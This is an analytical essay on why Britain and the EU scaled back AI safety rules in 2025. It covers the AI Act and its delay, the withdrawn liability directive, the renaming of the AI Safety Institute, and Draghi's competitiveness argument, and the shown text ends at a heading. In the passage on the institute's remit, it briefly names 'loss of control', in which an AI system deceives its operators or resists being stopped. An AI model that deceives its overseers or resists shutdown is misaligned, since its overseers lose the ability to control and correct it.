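# Competitiveness arguments in the British and European retreat from AI safety rules in 2025

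## The rules, the institutions and the order of events

In 2025 the British government and the European Union pulled back from plans to make artificial intelligence safer by law. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put off a bill on the most powerful AI models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, withdrew a draft directive on liability for harm from AI. It also proposed to delay and trim the AI Act, the general law on AI that the EU had adopted in 2024. The changes to the AI Act became law in July 2026.

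Politicians defended much of the retreat as a way to keep up with the United States and China. Other possible explanations are that London and Brussels gave way to American pressure, that technology companies lobbied well, or that some of the rules were already in legal or political trouble. Judging between these explanations takes some knowledge of what the rules required and who had the power to change them.

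### The AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As a regulation, it binds companies directly in every member state, without governments first having to write it into national law as they must with a directive. It also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Most duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts a system on the market under its own name. The "deployer", the company or public body that uses the system, has lighter duties.

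The Act sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide to the law, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans practices at the highest level, including social scoring, scraping CCTV footage to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The original text had eight bans, and the 2026 amendments added a ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Companies may sell high-risk systems, the second level, only under certain conditions. Limited-risk systems, the third level, mostly carry transparency duties, so that people know when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a synthetic image. All other systems carry almost no new duties.

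The AI Act can class a system as high-risk because of how it is used or because of the product it is part of. Annex III lists sensitive areas of use, such as hiring, education and credit, so it covers a program that sorts CVs. Annex I lists existing EU product safety laws, including those for medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system that acts as a safety component in one of these products is high-risk if the product already needs an outside safety assessment. The Commission's guide gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. The maker of a surgical robot must therefore comply with both medical device law and the AI Act, and complaints about overlapping rules come from this kind of double regulation.

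The core duties are the same for both kinds. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026), a paper on how regulators and engineers can learn from applying the Act, lists them from Articles 9 to 15 as risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These duties are broad, and the Act gives an engineer no benchmark or pass mark for showing that a system is "robust". The paper points out that, for many of the required properties, experts have not agreed on what result would count as compliance. Harmonised standards, the European technical standards that let a firm show it meets a legal requirement, are supposed to fill much of this gap. Without them a company can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what compliance means, without knowing whether the authorities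 will agree.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, in a separate chapter because their makers cannot know in advance what customers will do with them. Article 53 requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These added duties are the part of the Act closest to what AI researchers usually mean by safety.

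Enforcement is also split between the Commission, which alone polices general-purpose models, and national authorities, which police most high-risk systems. Marcelin explains this division in *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

The original version of the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* spread the main rules over four dates between February 2025 and August 2027. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), later moved both dates for the rules on high-risk AI systems.

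| Rules | Original date | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; staff training in AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Transparency, such as marking synthetic content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged, but systems already on sale had until 2 December 2026 to mark their output |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
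| High-risk systems under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but models already on the market then had until 2027 to comply, and the Commission could not fine anyone under these rules before 2 August 2026, as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*. So in the second half of 2025, when the argument over delay was at its height, the high-risk duties did not yet apply and the duties on general-purpose models could not yet be enforced with fines.

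### How the EU makes and unmakes law

Most EU laws start as a proposal from the Commission, which the European Parliament and the Council of the EU can both amend. The proposal becomes law only if they agree on the same text. The Parliament has 720 elected members, and the Council consists of ministers representing the member states' governments.

In Parliament a proposal goes first to a committee, which appoints one member as "rapporteur" to draft its report and lead the negotiations. The other political groups appoint "shadow rapporteurs" to represent their positions, as the European Parliament's *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure* sets out. Other committees may give opinions or share the work. A committee can slow a proposal or recommend rejecting it long before the full Parliament votes. In the Council, national experts go through the text in a working party, and member states' ambassadors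 handle the more political disputes. Ministers normally decide by qualified majority, which requires at least 55 per cent of member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

Neither Parliament nor the Council faces a deadline at the first reading, so a proposal can lie untouched for years. When they want to agree, the process is faster. Their negotiators meet the Commission's in informal sessions called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council then confirm any deal in formal votes. More than 85 per cent of laws pass at the first reading or the beginning of the second, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. Because trilogues are private, it is harder to establish afterwards who insisted on what.

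The Commission can also withdraw a proposal. The EU's treaties do not explicitly state this power, and it was long disputed. The Court of Justice confirmed it in April 2015, in a case that Poptcheva (2015) describes in *The European Commission's right to withdraw a legislative proposal*. The Commission had proposed a faster way of granting financial aid to countries outside the EU, under which it would take each decision itself. Parliament and the Council agreed to keep those decisions for themselves. The Commission withdrew the whole proposal, and the Council sued, arguing that only objective circumstances, such as the passage of time or a lack of progress in the negotiations, could justify withdrawal. The Court ruled against the Council, holding that the Commission may withdraw a proposal when the planned amendments would defeat its purpose, so long as it gives reasons and has paid due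 regard to the legislators' concerns.

That ruling dealt with a proposal that the legislators were about to rewrite. An earlier ruling, from 1989, gives the Commission more freedom, allowing it to withdraw a proposal when reassessing the Union's interests makes the measure seem unnecessary. Each new Commission also customarily reviews the proposals it has inherited and drops those it does not want, a practice Poptcheva calls "political discontinuity". The present Commission took office on 1 December 2024 and announced which proposals it planned to withdraw ten weeks later.

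The AI Liability Directive was on that list. The Commission had proposed it in September 2022 to make it easier for people to sue over harm from AI, and by February 2025 neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position on it. The Commission therefore faced few constraints on withdrawing it. It can withdraw a proposal until the Council has acted, and its agreement with Parliament required a detailed explanation in advance only for proposals on which Parliament had already voted. In March 2026, after the directive had been withdrawn, the European Parliament (2026) approved a revised agreement, which adds that a commissioner must come and discuss a planned withdrawal if the responsible committees ask.

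The Commission can withdraw only proposals. The AI Act was already law, so to suspend or shorten it, the Commission had to propose an amending law and get both Parliament and the Council to approve it. An account of motives therefore has to explain why the Commission ended the proposed directive, but for the delay to the AI Act it also has to explain why national governments and a majority in Parliament voted for it.

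The delay was made through an omnibus, a single law that amends several others at once. The Commission has used omnibuses widely in its programme of "simplification", its word for cutting the cost and overlap of EU rules. It proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025 as an amendment to the AI Act and to a regulation on civil aviation. The final law of July 2026 also amends the EU's machinery regulation. That regulation does not appear in the proposal's title, as given in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), so it was added during the negotiations. Parliament's committees for the internal market and civil liberties handled the file jointly. The law passed in less than eight months, whereas the AI Liability Directive had spent more than two years before Parliament and the Council without reaching a full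 vote in either.

### The British institute

Britain had no general AI law in 2025, but it did have a testing body. The government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) on 2 November 2023, during the international AI Safety Summit in Britain, and built it from an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set its mission as keeping sudden advances in AI from catching Britain or humanity off guard.

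In practice this meant testing advanced models, researching safety and sharing what it learned with governments, companies and the public. The tests were to examine whether a model could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, and how easily users could get round its safeguards. They were also to cover harm to society, such as bias and manipulation, and loss of control, in which an AI system might deceive its operators or resist being stopped. The remit covered both safety and security from the start, fifteen months before the government changed the name.

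AISI has never had the power to block a model. Its founding document states that it "is not a regulator", will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. It could test a model before release only if the developer gave it access. The postponed bill would have required companies to hand over their models for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*. Arguments about AISI's name can overlook the fact that it had no binding rules to give up in February 2025.

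Postponing a British bill leaves fewer official records than withdrawing an EU proposal. The British government largely controls what comes before Parliament and when, so it can delay its own bill by not introducing it, without a vote or formal notice. The evidence on the British bill is therefore mainly press reports and ministers' remarks, while the EU's decisions are recorded in dated official documents, some of which give reasons.

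AISI has continued testing under its new name. In July 2026, after scrapping its technology ministry, the government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, the ministry that supports the prime minister (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization*, 2026).

### The order of events

Several of the events fall within six weeks at the start of 2025. Their closeness doesn't show that each caused the next, because the date of an announcement is a poor guide to when the decision was made. The Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) records three dates for the end of the AI Liability Directive, and accounts differ in which one they use.

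- 9 September 2024: Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, publishes his report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had asked him to write.
- 13 January 2025: The British government publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme for growth through AI.
- 20 January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek releases R1, a model that comes close to the best American ones, on the day Donald Trump returns to the US presidency.
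- 10 to 11 February 2025: Governments and companies meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit.
- 11 February 2025: In the evening, the Commission publishes a work programme that lists the AI Liability Directive for withdrawal.
- 14 February 2025: Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announces at the Munich Security Conference that AISI will become the AI Security Institute.
- 24 February 2025: The British press reports that the government has put off its AI bill until the summer.
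- 16 July 2025: The Commission approves the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, and it publishes the official notice on 6 October.
- 19 November 2025: The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI.
- 16 June 2026: Parliament votes for the omnibus, and the Council follows on 29 June.
- 8 July 2026: Parliament and the Council sign the omnibus into law.
- 27 July 2026: The omnibus enters into force, six days before the Annex III rules would have begun to apply.

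## What counts as a competitiveness argument, and what counts as a retreat

A firm is competitive if it can sell what it makes at prices that cover its costs, and a firm that fails at this for long goes out of business. Politicians borrow this idea when they call a country uncompetitive, which the American economist Paul Krugman thought was a mistake. In *Competitiveness* (Krugman, 1994), he pointed out that countries do not go out of business and have "no well-defined bottom line". The trade balance does not work as one. Mexico ran large trade surpluses in the 1980s because foreign investors had stopped lending to it, and it went into deficit after 1990, when they came back.

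Countries are also not rivals the way firms are. Coca-Cola sells almost nothing to Pepsi's workers, so Pepsi's gains tend to be Coca-Cola's losses. The big industrial economies are each other's main customers and suppliers, so growth in Europe gives American firms a larger market and American shoppers better and cheaper goods.

Krugman checked this against the American national accounts. If foreign competition were holding down living standards, the country's purchasing power would grow more slowly than its output, because its exports would buy fewer imports. From 1959 to 1973, output per hour worked grew by 1.85 per cent a year and purchasing power per hour by 1.87 per cent. From 1973 to 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Weaker domestic productivity growth explained 91 per cent of the slowdown in the growth of living standards. Krugman reported similar results for Europe and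 Japan and concluded that national "competitiveness" was in practice another word for domestic productivity.

A review of Krugman's work in The New York Review of Books argued that the idea of competitiveness still has some use because other countries' trade restrictions can lower living standards, though training, research and investment matter more. ITIF (2011), an American think tank that campaigns for innovation policy, argued that nations do compete, above all in innovation. It cited its own ranking, in which the United States came last of 40 countries and regions for improvement over a decade. But a ranking measures relative position, which Krugman argued has little effect on how well people live. His essay does allow a more useful exception, that countries compete for status and power. A government that fears a rival's army, or runs its hospitals on a rival's software, has reason to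 care who is ahead.

Krugman was also critical of European regulation. His essay opens with a 1993 summit where Jacques Delors, then president of the European Commission, blamed unemployment on a lack of competitiveness with the United States and Japan. Krugman found it more persuasive to blame Europe's own taxes, regulations and benefits. On this view, a rule that lowers productivity does harm whether or not the United States has the same rule, and it is a mistake to infer from an American lead that European rules must go.

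### Three arguments

Competitiveness framing means presenting a choice about AI rules mainly as a question of keeping up with other economies. Politicians used it in 2025 to make at least three different arguments.

The growth argument is the claim that rules slow firms down and widen Europe's productivity gap with the United States. Because it is about domestic productivity, it can withstand Krugman's objection if the facts support it, and Draghi tried to supply those facts in his report. The British version starts from the Labour government's promise of the highest sustained growth in the G7 group of rich democracies. The government's AI Opportunities Action Plan found it "hard to imagine" getting there without AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, infers that ministers will probably avoid strict rules that could deter investment or slow adoption. That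 is a fair prediction, but wanting growth from AI does not by itself imply light rules, since a hospital, for example, might buy AI sooner if it knew that someone had tested it.

The China-rivalry argument is the claim that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI and so should not adopt rules that slow them down. It concerns power, so Krugman's trade figures are not relevant to it. The argument is made mainly in Washington. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces it through both American parties and quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China". The researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), goes further and calls the story of a Chinese–American race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A European who uses the argument also has to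 show either that European firms are close enough to the lead for a European rule to affect who wins, or that European rules slow the American firms that are.

The dependence argument is that Europe relies too much on foreign technology, including American technology, and must build its own. Mügge and Saari (2025) asked in *The EU AI Policy Pivot* what would happen if President Trump forbade security updates to European Windows computers until Brussels did what he wanted.

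These arguments can lead to opposite policies. Mügge and Saari describe one camp in Brussels that wants deregulation and deeper markets so that firms can win on price or quality, and another that wants the state to build up European suppliers, for instance with "buy European" clauses in public purchasing. Someone in the second camp may well favour strict rules on foreign suppliers. Coletti, Ducci and Moro (2025) report in *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values* that the EU's own expert group on AI warned in 2019 that relying on providers from outside Europe carried security risks because safety standards differ there. An obvious remedy is to hold those providers to European standards. But someone who supports this may also want looser rules for European start-ups, and Mügge and Saari suggest that some apparent concessions to American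 companies may really have been aimed at European ones. A law that treats all providers alike cannot easily be strict with foreign suppliers and lenient with European start-ups.

Fear of falling behind has also served as a reason to regulate. Coletti and colleagues read 20 official EU documents on AI from 2018 onwards, marking passages with labels such as "the EU as lagging behind" and "China as a competitor". They found both themes in Commission papers from 2018. But the EU concluded at the time that it needed one set of rules and a single market, with trustworthy AI as its distinctive product. One of those papers played down the idea of a race and put more weight on using AI in ways that fit European values. So "Europe is behind" becomes an argument against a rule only when someone adds that the rule is part of the reason, or that removing it would help Europe catch up. A speech about the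 race without that claim is weak evidence about why a rule fell.

### What studies of policy texts have measured

Several researchers have tried to track such language systematically. The most direct figures for 2025 are in *Von der Leyen's downgraded priorities* (2025), an analysis by Eulytix and the European Policy Centre (EPC), a Brussels think tank. The two organisations divided the Commission's communications and legislative proposals from December 2024 to July 2025 into passages of two or three paragraphs. They used a small language model to compare the meaning of each passage with the seven chapters of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's political programme. If all chapters received equal attention, each would appear in about 14 per cent of passages. The chapter on prosperity and competitiveness appeared in 30 per cent (33 per cent in communications and 27 per cent in proposals),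 and defence and security in 28 per cent. Social policy appeared in 11 per cent and democracy in 7 per cent.

This is good evidence of what the Commission was talking about in the months when it dropped the AI Liability Directive. But it covers all policy, and a passage can resemble the competitiveness chapter without arguing for fewer rules. It also includes no figure for the previous Commission, so it cannot show that such talk had increased.

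The studies that look only at AI mostly count something other than competitiveness arguments. In *Tracing the Moving Target*, Deoda and Natani (2026) collected more than 500 documents from the EU's legal database, dating from January 2018 to 9 April 2025. "Trustworthy AI" appeared in 149 of them, with a peak in 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. "Ethical AI" appeared in 53, mostly around 2020 to 2022. These counts can't show whether competitiveness pushed ethics aside, because all 15 search terms concern ethics or regulation and none was "competitiveness" or "race". Mentions of ethics may have declined simply because the EU had finished writing the law.

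In *What Does AI Success Look Like*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) found the opposite of a retreat. In the EU texts, the focus moved from ethical principles to risk classification, compliance and enforcement, a change they call a "regulatory turn". They studied 13 documents published between 2018 and August 2025, eight of them from the EU, coding six by hand and using software to group sentences by topic in all 13. Their earlier study of EU texts alone, *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025), found the same change. This result is largely due to the sample, which consists of ethics guidelines, the AI Act and guidance on applying it, and leaves out the strategy papers and speeches in which politicians make the case for competitiveness.

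Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the European Parliament's narratives about AI, including those about global competition, barely changed from 2020 to 2024, according to CAIS's summary of their work, *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The period they studied ends just before the retreat.

Studies that focus on race language give Europe a minor role. Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025), in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, report on 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU. All three powers sometimes treat AI as a contest that one side must lose and sometimes as a field where everyone can gain, but the EU leans towards cooperation and the United States towards relative advantage. The papers they cite date from about 2017 to 2021. Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026), in *Great power competition for global leadership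 in artificial intelligence (AI)*, compared official narratives from the same three powers and concluded that the EU appears "more as a bystander" to the race between the other two.

In *Catching Up or Falling Behind*, Schramm used language models to classify the conclusions of European leaders' summits and the speeches of commissioners from 1960 to 2024, the longest period of any of these studies. Competitiveness came up regularly throughout. The main rivals were long the United States and Japan, and attention shifted towards China only recently. If European leaders have worried about competitiveness for sixty years, and wrote the AI Act while worrying about it, then the worry alone cannot explain why they changed course in 2025. None of these studies covers British policy texts, so even this evidence is missing for Britain.

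### American pressure and internal causes

A government can drop a rule without believing any of the three arguments. The American-pressure explanation is that the UK and the EU dropped rules to avoid US retaliation or to win US goodwill and investment. The internal explanation is that a rule was dropped for reasons specific to it, such as overlap with other law, lack of a majority or missing standards.

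Scholars disagree along these lines about why the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn. Coletti and colleagues write that the withdrawal was "influenced by US interests", but they mention this in passing and offer no evidence. Mügge and Saari think the Commission could not gather enough support to push the directive forward, and call the withdrawal "a sign of dissensus, not consensus". Both could be partly right, since a proposal with little support is easy to give up.

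American pressure is also hard to separate from the dependence argument. Mügge and Saari observe that the Trump administration's belligerence convinced many in Brussels that relying on American technology was a weakness. The same threat can therefore make one official want to drop a rule and another want to buy European technology.

### Four kinds of retreat

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American research institute, described the EU's change of course as a "partial regulatory rollback". The retreat took several forms, which differ in what people lose.

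A government that repeals a rule in force takes away a protection people have, and one that suspends such a rule takes it away for a time. The omnibus postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties before they applied, so people had to wait longer for a protection they had never had. The Commission abandoned the AI Liability Directive while it was still a proposal, so people lost only the prospect of a protection, which Parliament and the Council might have rejected or diluted anyway. When a government changes a body's priorities or name, as with AISI, the loss depends on whether the work changes too, and renaming a body that still runs the same tests is hardly a retreat.

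Britain's postponed bill is hard to classify. Postponing a bill that nobody has introduced is formally a delay, but if ministers keep postponing it, they will have abandoned the proposal without announcing the decision.

A government that delays a rule because the technical standards are not ready is not necessarily retreating. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2025) explains that the authorities presume a firm which follows a harmonised standard complies with the requirement it covers. Without that presumption, the firm may spend a good deal on a method that the authorities later reject. A short delay could therefore produce better compliance than an early start, and someone who fully supports the rule could vote for the delay.

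There are still reasons for suspicion. The Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies cannot produce standards or produce inadequate ones. A standard that arrives the year after next also won't help a person whom a hiring program wrongly rejects next year.

"Retreat" is best defined by what happens to the protection, regardless of motive. A delay because standards are not ready is then a retreat with an internal cause. Its seriousness depends on whether it lasts longer than the standards need, whether it covers duties that do not rely on them, and whether the duties come back in full.

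### Five tests

**The reasons officials gave** show which arguments they expected to persuade their audience, but are poor evidence of motive. In February 2025 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the press that the EU was not backing down under American coercion. As Mügge and Saari point out, admitting to coercion would have hurt the EU's pride and credibility, so she had reason to deny it whether or not it was true. A reason is better evidence of motive if it embarrasses the person who gives it, or if officials recorded it before the dispute became public.

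The order of events is more useful for ruling out causes than for proving them, especially when so much happened within a few weeks. JD Vance, the American vice-president, attacked "onerous international rules" at the Paris summit, which ended on 11 February 2025. The Commission published its list of withdrawals that same evening, too soon for his remarks to have prompted it, since a work programme takes longer than an afternoon to draft. Earlier American threats could still have played a part.

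Letters, meeting records and votes can show who wanted a change and who had access to the people deciding. But companies ask for much more than they get, so a request that matches the outcome may still have made no difference. The case for influence is stronger if officials changed their position after a meeting or copied a lobbyist's wording. It also needs to explain why lobbying would succeed in 2025 and not before. Mügge and Saari note that business-friendly politicians and technology lobbyists had been sceptical of regulation all along. In their account, the change was that supporters of strong rules had grown disillusioned by how hard they were to enforce.

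**What was cut and what was kept.** Each cause should leave a different pattern in the rules.

| If this was the main cause | Officials would cut or delay | They would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Growth argument | Duties that cost European firms most | Rules that are cheap or replace 27 national ones |
| China-rivalry argument | Duties on makers of the most advanced models | Duties on everyday uses, such as hiring |
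| Dependence argument | Duties on European start-ups | Duties on large foreign suppliers |
| American pressure | Duties that weigh on large American companies | Duties that fall mainly on Europeans |
| Internal causes | Duties that overlap, lack standards or lack a majority | Duties that are ready to apply |

The patterns overlap, and a law that three institutions negotiated will rarely match only one row. Mügge and Saari argue that policymakers were already widening loopholes in the AI Act to weaken it "without changing its letter", so a duty that remains in the text may have lost much of its force.

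One test is whether the same thing happened where the supposed cause was absent. The Commission was also simplifying rules unrelated to AI. If it treated them much as it treated the AI Act, a race for AI cannot be the whole explanation. Britain offers another comparison. It was outside the EU's simplification programme and had no AI Act to cut back, yet its government delayed its AI bill in the same month that the Commission announced the end of the AI Liability Directive. This test comes closest to an experiment, but it is crude because there are so few cases, Britain and the EU differ in many ways, and similar decisions can have different causes.

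## Draghi's argument that regulation holds Europe back

Mario Draghi's report *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) is the fullest statement of the growth argument. Ursula von der Leyen asked him for it in September 2023, and the Commission published it a year later in two parts, a strategy of about 60 pages and a much longer analysis. Von der Leyen included many of its recommendations in the letters that set each new commissioner's tasks, according to the European Commission's *The Draghi report on EU competitiveness*. The Commission also based its five-year plan of January 2025, the "competitiveness compass", on Draghi's analysis.

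Draghi argues that Europe fell behind in productivity because it missed the digital revolution, that AI gives it another chance, and that precautionary rules hamper its technology firms. He concludes that the EU should simplify those rules. The evidence for the first claim is good, but there is less evidence for the later steps of the argument.

### From slow growth to simpler rules

Draghi starts with the gap in output between the American and EU economies, which widened at 2015 prices from just over 15 per cent in 2002 to 30 per cent in 2023. Part of this is due to America's faster population growth. Per person, and adjusted for the cost of living, the gap grew only from 31 to 34 per cent. Draghi attributes about 70 per cent of that per-person gap to lower productivity in the EU. European labour productivity rose from 22 per cent of the American level in 1945 to 95 per cent in 1995, but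 has since fallen below 80 per cent.

Draghi expects slow productivity growth to matter more as Europe ages. By 2040 the EU's workforce will be shrinking by almost 2 million people a year. If productivity keeps growing at 0.7 per cent a year, its average since 2015, GDP will do no more than hold constant until 2050. Europe would have to scale back its plans for technology, climate, defence or welfare, which is why Draghi calls slow growth "an existential challenge".

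To find where the gap comes from, Draghi compares the two economies without their main information and communication technology (ICT) sectors. Outside these sectors, productivity grew by 0.8 per cent a year in the United States from 2000 to 2019, and by 0.6 per cent in ten EU countries. Those ten did slightly worse than the EU as a whole, so Draghi treats the real difference as close to zero. Outside ICT, the EU did better than the United States from 2013 to 2019. When he presented the report, Draghi said that without American high tech "EU productivity would be slightly better" (ANSA, *AI opens window of opportunities for EU*, 2024). His wording was looser than the report's calculation, which compares growth rates, not levels.

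The calculation shows where the gap widened but not why. Draghi acknowledges that it may also understate the role of technology, because American banks and professional firms became more productive partly by using ICT well.

The second step in Draghi's argument concerns AI. Foundation models are the large models on which other companies build applications, and about 70 per cent of those developed since 2017 came from the United States. His report's volume of analysis puts the American share at 73 per cent and China's at 15 per cent. Draghi thinks Europe has largely lost the market for cloud computing, in which firms rent storage and processing power. Three American companies have about 65 per cent of the European market, and the largest European company has 2 per cent. He is more hopeful about AI built for particular industries. Europe hosts around 22 per cent of the world's activity in autonomous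 robotics, and he wants the EU to help pay for specialised models in ten industries, including cars, energy and healthcare.

A count of models is a poor measure of how many firms benefit from them. Draghi himself treats the use of AI in existing European industries as critical to higher productivity, and Europe could gain a great deal from using models even if it lagged in building them.

In the third step of his argument, Draghi blames regulation. According to Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, EU digital laws tend to restrict companies in advance to prevent harm, whereas American regulators usually wait for evidence of harm. Draghi counts around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. As an example of this precautionary approach, he cites the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount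 of computing power. He notes that some leading models had already passed that threshold.

These counts do not measure the cost of regulation. The 270 regulators average ten for each of the 27 countries, and the count of laws treats one that opens a market the same as one that restricts it. Draghi also compares about 13,000 acts that the EU passed from 2019 to 2024 with about 3,500 American federal laws and 2,000 resolutions. The American figures leave out the many binding rules that agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency write without going through Congress. Draghi acknowledges that differences between the two legal systems obscure the comparison.

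The computing threshold is a strange example of a rule that holds Europe back, because most companies that build very large models are American. Draghi also expects the next generation of models to cost up to $1 billion each to train, and $10 billion by the end of the decade. A company that can raise that much can probably afford the tests and paperwork, and a European company that can't is held back by a lack of funding rather than by the threshold.

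Draghi's argument about small firms is better. Much of the cost of complying with a law is the same whatever a company's size, so small companies spend a larger share of their income on it. Draghi concludes that often only larger companies, many from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that some young technology firms may choose not to operate in the EU at all.

As a remedy, Draghi proposes a Commission vice-president for simplification. He also wants each new Commission to spend at least its first six months testing existing rules before it proposes new ones. He would cut reporting duties by 25 per cent, and by up to 50 per cent for small and medium-sized firms. For AI, he recommends harmonising national "sandboxes", where firms try out new systems under a regulator's supervision. He also recommends reviewing the main AI rules regularly, perhaps every three years, and removing overlaps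 between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. None of the seven proposals in his chapter on computing and AI is to delay the AI Act.

That chapter is unclear about whether simplification would weaken protections. Draghi writes of an "unavoidable trade-off" between stronger safeguards in advance and lighter rules that encourage investment, yet he wants the lighter rules "without lowering consumer standards". Where two laws require the same document, the EU can drop one requirement without reducing anyone's protection. But a real trade-off would leave someone less protected, and Draghi doesn't identify which safeguards he would give up.

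### Capital, energy and fragmented markets

Regulation is a fairly small part of the report. In the strategy, the section on simplifying rules fills less than two pages. In the volume of analysis, the section on that topic begins on page 317, after 40 pages on energy and 18 on investment. These page counts somewhat understate the importance of regulation, because rules also come up in the chapters on individual industries. Still, the foreword lists three barriers, which are Europe's lack of focus, wasted common resources and poor coordination between governments, and it mentions regulatory burdens only as an example of the first.

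Draghi gives far more attention to investment. He estimates that the EU needs an extra €750 to 800 billion a year to digitalise, decarbonise and defend itself. That is 4.4 to 4.7 per cent of its GDP, whereas Marshall Plan aid came to 1 to 2 per cent of the recipients' GDP. He doubts that private investors can provide most of the money without public support, and recommends that the EU borrow jointly for some projects.

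The shortage of capital already affects AI companies. Draghi reports that in 2023 venture capitalists, who buy stakes in young companies, invested an estimated $8 billion in AI in the EU, compared with $68 billion in the United States and $15 billion in China. He thinks this is partly because start-ups in Europe need less money, since each member state has its own rules on matters such as tax and insolvency, which leaves them less room to grow. Of 147 start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. By one estimate he cites, the remaining barriers to trade within the EU cost it around 10 per cent of potential GDP.

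Energy prices are another handicap. When Draghi wrote, EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and four to five times as much for natural gas.

In the surveys Draghi cites, companies name energy prices and a lack of skills about as often as regulation. More than 60 per cent of EU companies see regulation as an obstacle to investment, around 60 per cent call energy prices a major impediment, and almost 60 per cent say the same of a lack of skills.

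Politicians who used Draghi's report to justify cutting AI rules were therefore taking up a small part of it. Simplifying rules is politically attractive because governments can do it without raising new money or agreeing on common debt. Draghi said in 2025 that regulation was where the EU could act "fastest and most decisively", which may be one reason this part of his programme moved ahead.

### The United States and China in the report

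Draghi mainly compares Europe with the United States on productivity, research spending and the size of technology companies, but he also wants to keep the United States as a supplier. He recommends low trade barriers for digital goods and services so that Europeans can get the latest American AI models and processors, and he thinks it is too late to build European challengers to the big American cloud companies. He makes a mild version of the dependence argument, in that he wants European control of security and encryption for sensitive data.

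China worries Draghi more as a manufacturer. The European Central Bank found that China competes directly with euro-area exporters in nearly 40 per cent of sectors, up from 25 per cent in 2002. He is particularly concerned about subsidised Chinese clean technology and electric cars, and about Europe's reliance on Chinese minerals.

Draghi wants to close the "innovation gap with the US and China", but his chapter on AI does not claim that democracies must beat China to advanced AI and should loosen their rules to do so. He also warns against treating competitiveness as "a zero-sum game" over market shares and trade surpluses, a position close to Krugman's. The report therefore supports the growth argument well but gives little support to the China-rivalry argument.

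### The speech of September 2025

A year later, on 16 September 2025, Draghi and von der Leyen opened a conference in Brussels on what the EU had done since the report. In his speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) relied more heavily on the fear of falling behind. He said that competitors in the United States and China were "far less constrained" and that carrying on as usual meant accepting defeat. The ECB now put the extra investment needed at nearly €1,200 billion a year for 2025 to 2031, mainly because of defence. Governments would have to provide 43 per cent of it, up from 24 per cent.

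Draghi asked for a more limited change to the AI Act than the general tone of his speech might suggest: a pause in the next stage, the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, "until we better understand the drawbacks". He said the first rules, including the bans, had "landed without major complications", and that codes of practice signed by most big developers, together with Commission guidelines, had made responsibilities clearer. In July the heads of 40 European technology companies had asked for a two-year pause in the Act's implementation, according to PYMNTS, an American business news site.

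Draghi's target had changed since the report, where his example of an AI Act rule that hampered innovation was the extra duties on powerful general-purpose models. In the speech he objected little to the rules for those models, although he still wanted authorities to judge models after the fact by their "real-world capabilities and demonstrated risks". Euronews (2025) observed that he had not looked closely at how the code of practice for general-purpose models would affect developers' use of training data.

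Draghi justified the pause by saying that the drawbacks of the high-risk rules were uncertain. He didn't claim that the rules had done damage, since they had not yet applied to anyone. Uncertainty can justify a pause if someone uses the time to find out what compliance costs, for example by testing the duties with volunteer companies, but a pause alone doesn't produce that information.

### Where the 20 per cent comes from

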